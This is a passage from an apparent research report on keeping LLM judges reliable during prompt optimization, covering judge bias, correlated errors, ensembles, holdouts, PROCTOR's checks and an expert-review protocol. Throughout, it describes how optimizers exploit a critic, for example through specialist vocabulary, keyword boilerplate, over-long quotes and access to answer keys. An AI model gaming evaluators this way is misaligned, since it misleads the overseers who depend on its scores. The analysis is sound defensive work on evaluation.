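### Tuning the critic to human labels

The most direct repair is to compare the critic's ratings with human ratings and revise the rubric until they agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six rounds of this for the judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 54 repositories, and the average size of its errors:

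| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for code that never unsubscribes from events | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

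None of the four rubric revisions produced more exact matches than the original. In round 6, Wahi changed only the order of the score and rationale in the judge's reply. A language model writes one token at a time, so the score can depend on the rationale only if the rationale comes first.

This change is easy to make and probably worthwhile, but the evidence for it is thin. The gain is three repositories over the original rubric and five over round 5. Even if only those five results changed, all five would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. The drop in average error is somewhat more encouraging. Four unsuccessful revisions don't show that rewriting a rubric never works.

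The labels are another weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. The other 39 got their labels from a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, so the table mostly measures agreement between two models.

Tuning can also overfit the critic, as with the judge whose agreement fell from 80% on its 15 tuning cases to 51.9% on the full set. If it still matched 12 of those 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Errors in the model-made labels could explain part of the drop. The hypothesis team should therefore keep some human-rated hypotheses as a holdout.

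### A different model as critic

The team might choose a critic from a different company than the model that writes the hypotheses, because judges often favor their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a judge ranked its own medical answer with how other judges ranked the same answer, so that a judge would not be counted as biased just because its answer was good. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did, even Qwen, which put its own answer first in fewer than 1% of its judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the text.

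A judge can also favor answers from models related to it. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared answers from all four families, but no judge rated its own output. Qwen answers won 62.0% of their comparisons when the judge was a Qwen model and 54.4% when it was from another family, counting ties as half a win. The same-family advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

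These model families date from 2024. The size of the bias varies widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a bias toward their own output, two weaker Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had a bias against its own output. *UDA* (2025) reports bias values from −38% to +90% on a single dataset.

If one model writes every hypothesis, a fixed bonus from the critic for that model's writing wouldn't change which prompt wins. But the bonus may depend on the wording. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family. Controlling for this difference reduced their preference for that text by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. If it does, a prompt could gain points by making hypotheses sound more like the critic's own writing, and a new critic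 would then favor a different style.

Different models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

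Even a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, possibly because human raters follow conventions missing from the rubric. If so, the team would need to change the rubric, since any judge that followed it literally would make the same errors.

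### Several critics

Combining critics helps to the extent that they make different errors. Verga and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single judge with a panel of diverse models, and Awuni and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such panels can outperform individual judges. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking, but some exploits worked on every model in the group.

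A team with several critics can use their mean rating or, more cautiously, the lowest. With invented ratings from three critics:

| Prompt | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Better, but critic 3 underrates it | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.0 | 4 |
| Exploits an error of critic 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 5 |
| Exploits an error all three share | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.7 | 8 |

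Ranking prompts by their mean rating puts the prompt that exploits critic 1 ahead of the sound one. Ranking by the lowest rating corrects this, but it also puts the better prompt last because one critic rated it too harshly. The prompt that exploits an error the critics share ranks first under both rules.

Afrin and Shihab show why adding critics doesn't solve this. Suppose each critic's error is a shared part *c* plus an individual part *u*, all independent of one another. With *J* critics, the error of the mean rating has variance

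$$\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Adding critics shrinks the second term but not the first. Disagreement between critics depends only on *u*, so it can't reveal a shared error. If every critic gives a score of 9 to a hypothesis, its quality might be 9, or it might be 5 with a shared error of 4. The ratings would be identical, so the team needs outside evidence to tell which is true.

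One way to describe the loss is to ask how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the answer is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, so together they are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges above, with a correlation of 0.56, are equivalent to only 1.4. Adding five judges based on small open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3% on the same pairs, so independence doesn't always make up for weaker judges.

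An optimizer that counts every vote as separate evidence will also overestimate the certainty of its results. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs. Counting the votes as independent made the difference between the two sets of responses statistically significant, while counting each pair once did not.

Afrin and Shihab tested five evaluator models on 120 arithmetic problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a very small language model. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Ranking answers by their mean rating across the five evaluators picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and ranking them by their lowest rating did so for 13. The best single evaluator picked a correct answer for 9. These differences could be due to chance, though combining the ratings did slightly better than the average single evaluator. Combining them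 reduced the overrating of selected answers more clearly than it improved the selection.

GMPO, a current prompt optimizer, also uses several judges. In *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three open models to calculate how improbable the reference answers were under each candidate prompt, rather than to rate outputs against a rubric. GMPO puts each model's results on a common scale, so that no model dominates, and picks the prompt with the lowest average improbability.

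On mathematics and reasoning tasks, GMPO's prompts averaged 84.2% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for PMPO, an earlier method based on the same kind of measure. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, GPT-4 Turbo compared each method's responses with those of a reference model. PMPO had the higher win rate, 51.5% against 48.6%, but its responses were longer. After a correction for length, GMPO led 45.6% to 42.6%. This is consistent with the idea that using several judges makes it harder to exploit any one of them. But GMPO also revises prompts differently from PMPO, so the extra judges may not explain its lead. The hypothesis team couldn't use GMPO anyway, because the team has no reference answers.

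### Comparisons instead of ratings

A critic that rates one hypothesis at a time may give many of them the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 user requests from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same request tied about two-thirds of the time. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

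Landesberg then showed the judge two answers side by side and asked which was better. Over 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge's choices captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. These results were inflated by 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Stricter tests with four answers didn't always show a gain.

Ties probably matter less to a prompt optimizer, which averages ratings over many questions. Comparisons also introduce their own error. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Judges choosing at random would reverse only half their verdicts, so these judges must have been partly influenced by the order of the answers. Running both orders and treating a reversal as a tie cancels this effect, but it doubles the number of calls and discards any real preference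 on those pairs.

Comparing outputs side by side doesn't stop a critic from favoring specialist vocabulary either. PrefPO selected prompts this way, and GPT-4.1 flagged 37% of them as gaming the criteria.

### Itemized rubrics and sources

A rubric could replace a novelty rating from 0 to 10 with specific questions, such as whether any of the supplied papers proposes the same relationship, or whether the hypothesis names a result that would count against it. The team could then check the critic's accuracy on each question. But each question also gives the optimizer something specific to satisfy. The sentence "A negative result would count against this hypothesis" fits almost any hypothesis and could earn the point without making the idea easier to test.

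Wahi proposes a stricter version for code. One model call would list the facts without scoring them, two more would argue for a high and a low score, and a fourth would decide the score. A confirmed resource leak would limit the robustness score to 2, however persuasive the favorable argument. Wahi hasn't tested this design, and the score limits added in rounds 3 and 5 didn't improve agreement. The design would also depend on a model to confirm the leak.

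The critic needs access to evidence to judge it. The hypothesis team could supply relevant papers and have the critic find a passage that supports each factual claim. This would address the largest omission from the current rubric, and a person could check the critic's work by reading the passages. But a hypothesis could still include well-supported facts that have little to do with its main claim.

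The rule for matching text to a source can also be wrong. In Wahi's contract reviews, a program compared the passage the model quoted with the passage a human had marked. It divided the number of different words the passages shared by the number of different words in the two combined, and passed the answer if the result was at least 0.5. If the human marked 40 different words and the model quoted only the 15 that mattered, the score would be 15/40, or 0.375, and the correct answer would fail. This happened in practice when models left out boilerplate. If the model instead quoted 70 different words that included all 40, it would score 40/70, or 0.57, and pass. An optimizer could exploit this by telling the model to quote more text than it needs.

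### Estimates of uncertainty

A critic that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could send those cases to a person. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that common measures of a judge's uncertainty, such as its stated confidence or its consistency over repeated runs, are often biased, unstable, overconfident or costly. The format of the question also affects how accurate the probabilities are. When Landesberg asked a judge for the probability that one answer was better, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for probabilities taken from the model's tokens.

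*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns a rating into a range with a statistical guarantee. In the simplest version, the team collects 99 hypotheses rated by both the critic and humans, then sorts the differences between the two ratings by size. If the 90th smallest difference is 2 points, the range is the critic's rating plus or minus 2. For new hypotheses from the same source, that range will contain the human rating at least 90% of the time.

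The guarantee may not hold after optimization, because the new prompt produces a different kind of hypothesis. Even before optimization, the 10% of hypotheses that fall outside the range could all be ones the critic overrates. Scoring each prompt by the lower end of the range wouldn't help, since subtracting 2 from every rating leaves the ranking unchanged. To change the ranking, the range would have to be wider for doubtful hypotheses, and even then the critic's most harmful errors may be on hypotheses that don't look doubtful.

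*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a human would agree with a judge's comparison. It first uses a few comparisons that people have checked to estimate the judge's reliability on similar ones, then sends uncertain ones to people for review and updates its estimates with the new labels. This is a sensible way to use limited human time, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with an optimizer. If a new exploit resembled cases in which the judge had been right, the method might never send it for review.

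### Testing the critic on optimized outputs

A judge that agrees well with people on average can still be poor at comparing answers to the same request. The scores from Landesberg's judge correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Some requests tend to get better answers from every model, and a judge can match the reference scores fairly well just by recognizing those requests. The lower figure is the relevant one for a prompt optimizer, because it compares prompts on the same questions.

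A critic's agreement with experts can also fall sharply when the outputs change. Suppose the hypothesis team's critic agrees with experts on 90% of ordinary hypotheses but is wrong about all of the 1% that contain a certain exploit. It agrees on about 91% of the rest. If an optimized prompt puts the exploit in 80% of its hypotheses, agreement falls to about 18%, even though the critic hasn't changed.

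To test for this, the team could run the optimizer, then generate hypotheses for 100 new questions with both the starting prompt and the optimized one. Experts would choose the better hypothesis in each pair without knowing which prompt produced it. If the critic prefers the optimized prompt's hypothesis on 80 questions and the experts prefer it on 50, the apparent improvement is probably an exploit. Repeating the comparison with prompts saved during the run, as in the earlier test for copied ideas, would show roughly when the critic and the experts began to disagree. The experts should also examine the highest-rated hypotheses.

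Experts make errors too, and a single expert's error can look like one that all the critics share. Afrin and Shihab describe a correction that uses two independent sources of human or other outside ratings. If *e* is the critic's error and *η*<sub>1</sub> and *η*<sub>2</sub> are the two experts' errors, and all three are independent, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(e-\eta_1,\;e-\eta_2)=\operatorname{Var}(e).$$

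The team can calculate the left-hand side by subtracting each expert's ratings from the critic's. If the critic's error has a variance of 1 and each expert's has a variance of 2, comparing the critic with only one expert would give a variance of 3, while the covariance gives the correct value of 1.

Two language models are a poor substitute for the experts because their errors are unlikely to be independent. They may also disagree about what is good. When Afrin and Shihab used two held-out models from different families as outside judges, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic but −0.21 on open-ended requests.

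If the test reveals an exploit, the team can repair the critic, but Wahi points out that later optimization responds to the repaired version. The team therefore needs to run the optimizer again and collect new expert judgments on its output. Even then, a good result applies only to the exploits that this optimizer could find with this budget.

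## Which limits on the search, and which checks before acceptance, help?

If the hypothesis team leaves its critic unchanged, it can still limit how hard the optimizer searches and check each new prompt before using it.

### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to test fewer prompts. In Wahi's five-output model, doing so protected quality from proxy A's rare errors but not from proxy B's common error. The right amount of searching therefore depends on the critic's errors, which the team doesn't know.

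Many optimizers stop when the score stops rising. PROCTOR, the system behind *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, stops after three iterations in a row without a better pass rate on its training cases. This saves money but gives little protection against reward hacking because, as Wahi points out, quality can start to fall before the proxy score levels off. Under proxy A, the average proxy score appears to level off between 400 and 800 draws, rising only from 0.989 to 0.999. By 400 draws, average quality has already dropped to 0.14, less than half its level with a single draw.

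A fixed limit on rounds would at least stop the search sooner. In the PrefPO experiment on instruction-following, 78% of PrefPO's prompts passed all 20 runs after five rounds, and 82% did after fifteen. TextGrad's share rose from 76% to 85%. Stopping at round five would have lowered these pass rates only slightly, but it's unclear whether the earlier prompts gamed the criteria less often.

### Finding the peak

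To stop at the right point, a team needs evidence of quality that doesn't come from the critic. HedgeTune, the algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, uses such evidence to choose the number of draws in best-of-n. It starts with a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts each proxy score to a percentile *u* between 0 and 1 and records the true score *r*(*u*) at that percentile. With *n* draws, average quality is

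$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

At the peak, the derivative is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor 1 + *n* log *u* is negative below the percentile *e*<sup>−1/*n*</sup> and positive above it, so a slight increase in *n* moves probability from outputs below that percentile to outputs above it. With eight draws, the cutoff is about the 88th percentile. More draws help as long as the outputs above the cutoff are better, on a weighted average, than those below it. HedgeTune solves the equation numerically and rounds *n* to a whole number.

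For example, suppose quality equals *u* up to the 90th percentile, and everything the critic rates higher than that is worthless. The integral then gives

$$f(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}\times 0.9^{\,n+1},$$

which peaks at about *n* = 2.6. Average quality is 0.41 with one draw, 0.49 with three and 0.34 with eight. This critic ranks 90% of ordinary outputs perfectly, yet the team should draw only three.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested their method on small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They had 12,600 responses to each of 800 requests. When quality rose and then fell as they drew more responses, they could find the number of draws at the peak. When a reward model's scores were at odds with quality throughout, the best choice was to ignore them. They measured quality with another reward model, trained on human preferences,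 so these experiments don't show how well the method works with a small number of expert ratings.

Prompts are harder to tune this way. In best-of-n, every output comes from the same model and prompt, so the team can use one scored sample to predict the result for many values of *n*. A revised prompt may produce hypotheses unlike any in that sample, so the team would need new true scores for each prompt it considered. The theorem that quality changes direction at most once depends on the mathematical form of methods like best-of-n, so quality could fall, recover and fall again over a series of revised prompts.

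Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model could supply the true scores, but then the hypothesis team would be tuning one proxy to another. A closer equivalent would be to save several prompts during the run, have experts compare the hypotheses each one produces, and keep the prompt whose hypotheses they prefer. Once the team had settled on a prompt, it could also use HedgeTune in its original form to decide how many hypotheses to draw for each question.

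### Making smaller edits

In a version of PrefPO called PrefPO-Minimal, Singhal and colleagues told the rewriting model to make minimal changes and not to add things ad hoc. The share of prompts flagged as gaming the criteria fell from 37% to 31%, but the share that passed all 20 runs also fell, from 82.4% to 75.7%. These drops amount to about nine and ten of the 148 prompts, respectively, and either could be due to chance. The clearest benefit is that the prompts were less than half as long as PrefPO's usual ones, which makes them easier to read.

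PROCTOR limits each revision to two edited instructions and one new example, but allows more edits when the prompt needs restructuring. The limit on examples is stricter because a model can copy an example directly, whereas an instruction can overfit only by being too narrow. New examples must replace names and dates with generic placeholders, recreate the pattern of a case without quoting it, and state the principle involved. A reviewing model also checks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case.

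A ban on specific details would be too strict, because some specific rules are correct. For example, a contract prompt might need a rule against terms longer than 24 months. The rule will hold for new contracts if the number comes from company policy, but it may not if the optimizer chose 24 because three failed cases happened to have longer terms. The wording could be the same either way, so the reviewer has to find out where the number came from.

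These limits are easy to get around, even by accident. Wahi notes that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that many small edits can add up to a large change. At one new example per round, a prompt could gain 50 examples in 50 rounds. He recommends tracking the prompt's total length and cumulative changes, and measuring how its outputs change on a separate set of inputs. A small edit can also have a large effect, which is a problem for limits on length too. "Use the field's specialist vocabulary" is short and contains no example or copied text, so it would pass all of these limits and could still exploit the hypothesis team's critic.

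### What a holdout can detect

A team can make its final check more independent by using new cases, a new evaluator, or both:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, same critic | A prompt that suits only the original questions | Exploits of the critic |
| Original questions, second evaluator | Exploits that work only on the first critic | Memorized questions, and errors both evaluators share |
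| New questions, second evaluator | Both of these faults | Errors both evaluators share |

The optimizer might add to the prompt a sample answer to one of the team's forty questions. This could raise the critic's rating for that question but not for new ones, so testing the prompt on new questions would expose the fault. A human expert is a better second evaluator than another language model, which may share the critic's errors.

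A holdout also becomes less reliable as the team reuses it. Suppose the team tests 20 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 50%, on 20 held-out pass/fail cases and keeps the one that scores highest. If the results are independent, the winning score will average about 71%. This happens even if the optimizer never sees the cases, because the team has used the holdout to choose a prompt.

PROCTOR hides the held-out cases from the models that diagnose failures and write edits, and gives the coordinating agent only the overall pass rate. It records a warning if the training score rises while the holdout score doesn't. Hiding the cases prevents direct copying, but if the team stops or rolls back the search whenever it sees a warning, the holdout again influences which prompt is chosen. Wahi therefore recommends a final set that nobody has used during development.

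*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to reuse a holdout, in which an analyst can work freely with the training data but can query the holdout only through an algorithm. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the algorithm releases a holdout result, with random noise added, when that result differs greatly from the training result. The number of false findings it can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size. With a holdout of only 20 cases, the noise would probably hide any realistic improvement, so a small team would do better to save a final set and use it once.

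### PROCTOR's acceptance checks

In PROCTOR, no component both proposes a change and applies it. One model call diagnoses the failures, another drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can run tests or change the prompt. A coordinating agent does both, and each draft has to pass three stages:

| Stage | Reasons for rejection | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
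| Mechanical checks | Too many edits or examples, instructions to use outside files or tools, or a broken output format | Almost nothing |
| Teacher's review | Instructions that are too narrow, wordy, disorganized or impossible to carry out | Thousands of tokens |
| Re-evaluation | A lower pass rate on the training cases | Tens of millions of tokens |

A draft that fails a mechanical check is rejected even if the Teacher would approve it, because the Teacher is also a language model and a bad draft may persuade it. The order of the checks also saves money. In one run on 100 cases, the three model calls used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

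The account lists 13 rejections or reversions over roughly 50 iterations on ten test suites. Six prompts lowered the pass rate, three told the model to use files or commands, and two added too many examples. The other two involved the code judge's missing rubric and a failed canary case.

The six new prompts that lowered the pass rate had all passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The drops showed up only when PROCTOR ran the new prompts, which suggests that re-evaluation is worth the extra runs.

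The total of 13 probably overstates what the automatic checks caught. The instructions to the drafting model allowed three new examples while the check allowed only one, so the two rejections for extra examples came from a mismatch between PROCTOR's rules. The total also includes the missing rubric, although according to the same account, the automatic selection step promoted that prompt and a person caught the mistake. Nobody ran a comparison without the checks or counted the bad prompts that got through.

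The best evidence of a real gain is still the 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points in training and by 10.5 points on the holdout, a gain of two cases out of 19. But the checks didn't reject anything during that run, so the gain doesn't show whether they help.

Re-evaluation uses the same score as the optimizer, so it catches prompts that lower the score but not exploits that raise it. The keyword boilerplate in the contract project raised the pass rate sharply, so it would have passed re-evaluation easily. It could probably have passed the mechanical checks too, and then only the Teacher could have stopped it. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the drafting model gets up to three attempts and can use the earlier objections. The third draft may be an improvement, or it may only satisfy the Teacher more effectively.

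A canary case, which no legitimate method can pass, helps detect runs that have access to the answers, as one did in the contract project. Wahi cautions that a pass is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating, since a badly written case or a software bug could also cause it. He also advises keeping canaries out of the quality score.

The hypothesis team could use a canary to test its critic, even though it has no answer key to protect. If the critic receives earlier papers for comparison, the team could submit a hypothesis copied word for word from one of them. A high novelty rating would mean that the papers hadn't reached the critic, that the critic hadn't used them, or that the program had filled in a missing rating with a default.

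### A protocol for the hypothesis team

None of these checks involves anyone who can judge a hypothesis, so the team needs to add expert review. It can use its original forty questions for the search and collect 125 new ones, which should be fairly easy because the questions don't need answers. The team would use 25 of the new questions to choose among saved prompts and keep the other 100 unused until a final test.

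The reviewers should be two researchers in the field who didn't help build the critic. For each question, a reviewer sees one hypothesis from the starting prompt and one from an optimized prompt, in random order and without labels. The reviewer looks for supporting evidence and earlier sources, then chooses the hypothesis more worth testing. The costs below are based on 15 minutes per pair, which may be too little for difficult topics.

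| Step | Reject the prompt if | Cost | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every revision mechanically | A required section is missing, the output is unreadable, or the revision adds more than one example | Almost nothing | PROCTOR used similar checks, but without a comparison run |
| Save four prompts during the run and compare each with the starting prompt on 25 questions | Another saved prompt wins more often, or no saved prompt wins more than half its comparisons | 25 expert hours | Khalaf and colleagues tested the principle on best-of-n, not on prompts |
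| Read the chosen prompt and delete any exploit | The exploit can't be separated from the rest | An hour or two | Biddulph and Carroll tested deletion where they knew the true reward |
| Compare the chosen prompt with the starting prompt on the 100 unused questions | It wins fewer than 59 comparisons, or reviewers find at least ten more copied hypotheses than from the starting prompt | 30 expert hours | Proposed, not tested as a check on prompt optimizers |

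The final test takes 30 hours because both reviewers judge 20 of the pairs, which shows how often they agree. The team should decide in advance whose verdict counts on those pairs. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 55 hours of comparisons would cost $5,500. A team that can't afford this could stop after five rounds and go straight to reading the prompt and running the final test, although nobody has shown that five rounds is a safe limit.

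Whichever of the four saved prompts wins will look better than it is. If all four were equally good, luck alone could raise the winner's result by up to about 10 percentage points with 25 comparisons each. The final test therefore needs questions that weren't used to pick the winner.

If the optimized prompt is no better than the starting prompt, it has about a 4% chance of winning 59 or more of the 100 comparisons. If experts would really prefer its hypotheses 65% of the time, it passes about 91% of the time. At 60%, it passes only about 62% of the time, so the team will sometimes reject a modest improvement. This usually does little harm, because the old prompt still works. The limit on copied hypotheses would reject a harmless prompt about 6% of the time if a quarter of the hypotheses from both prompts were copies.

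While the experts judge the 200 hypotheses, the critic should rate the same ones, so that the team can compare their verdicts and look for exploits, as described earlier. If the team searches again, it can add the 100 questions to the search set, but it needs new ones for the next final test. The team should also count its attempts, because if it tests ten prompts that are no better than the original, each on new questions, there is about a 36% chance that at least one will pass.
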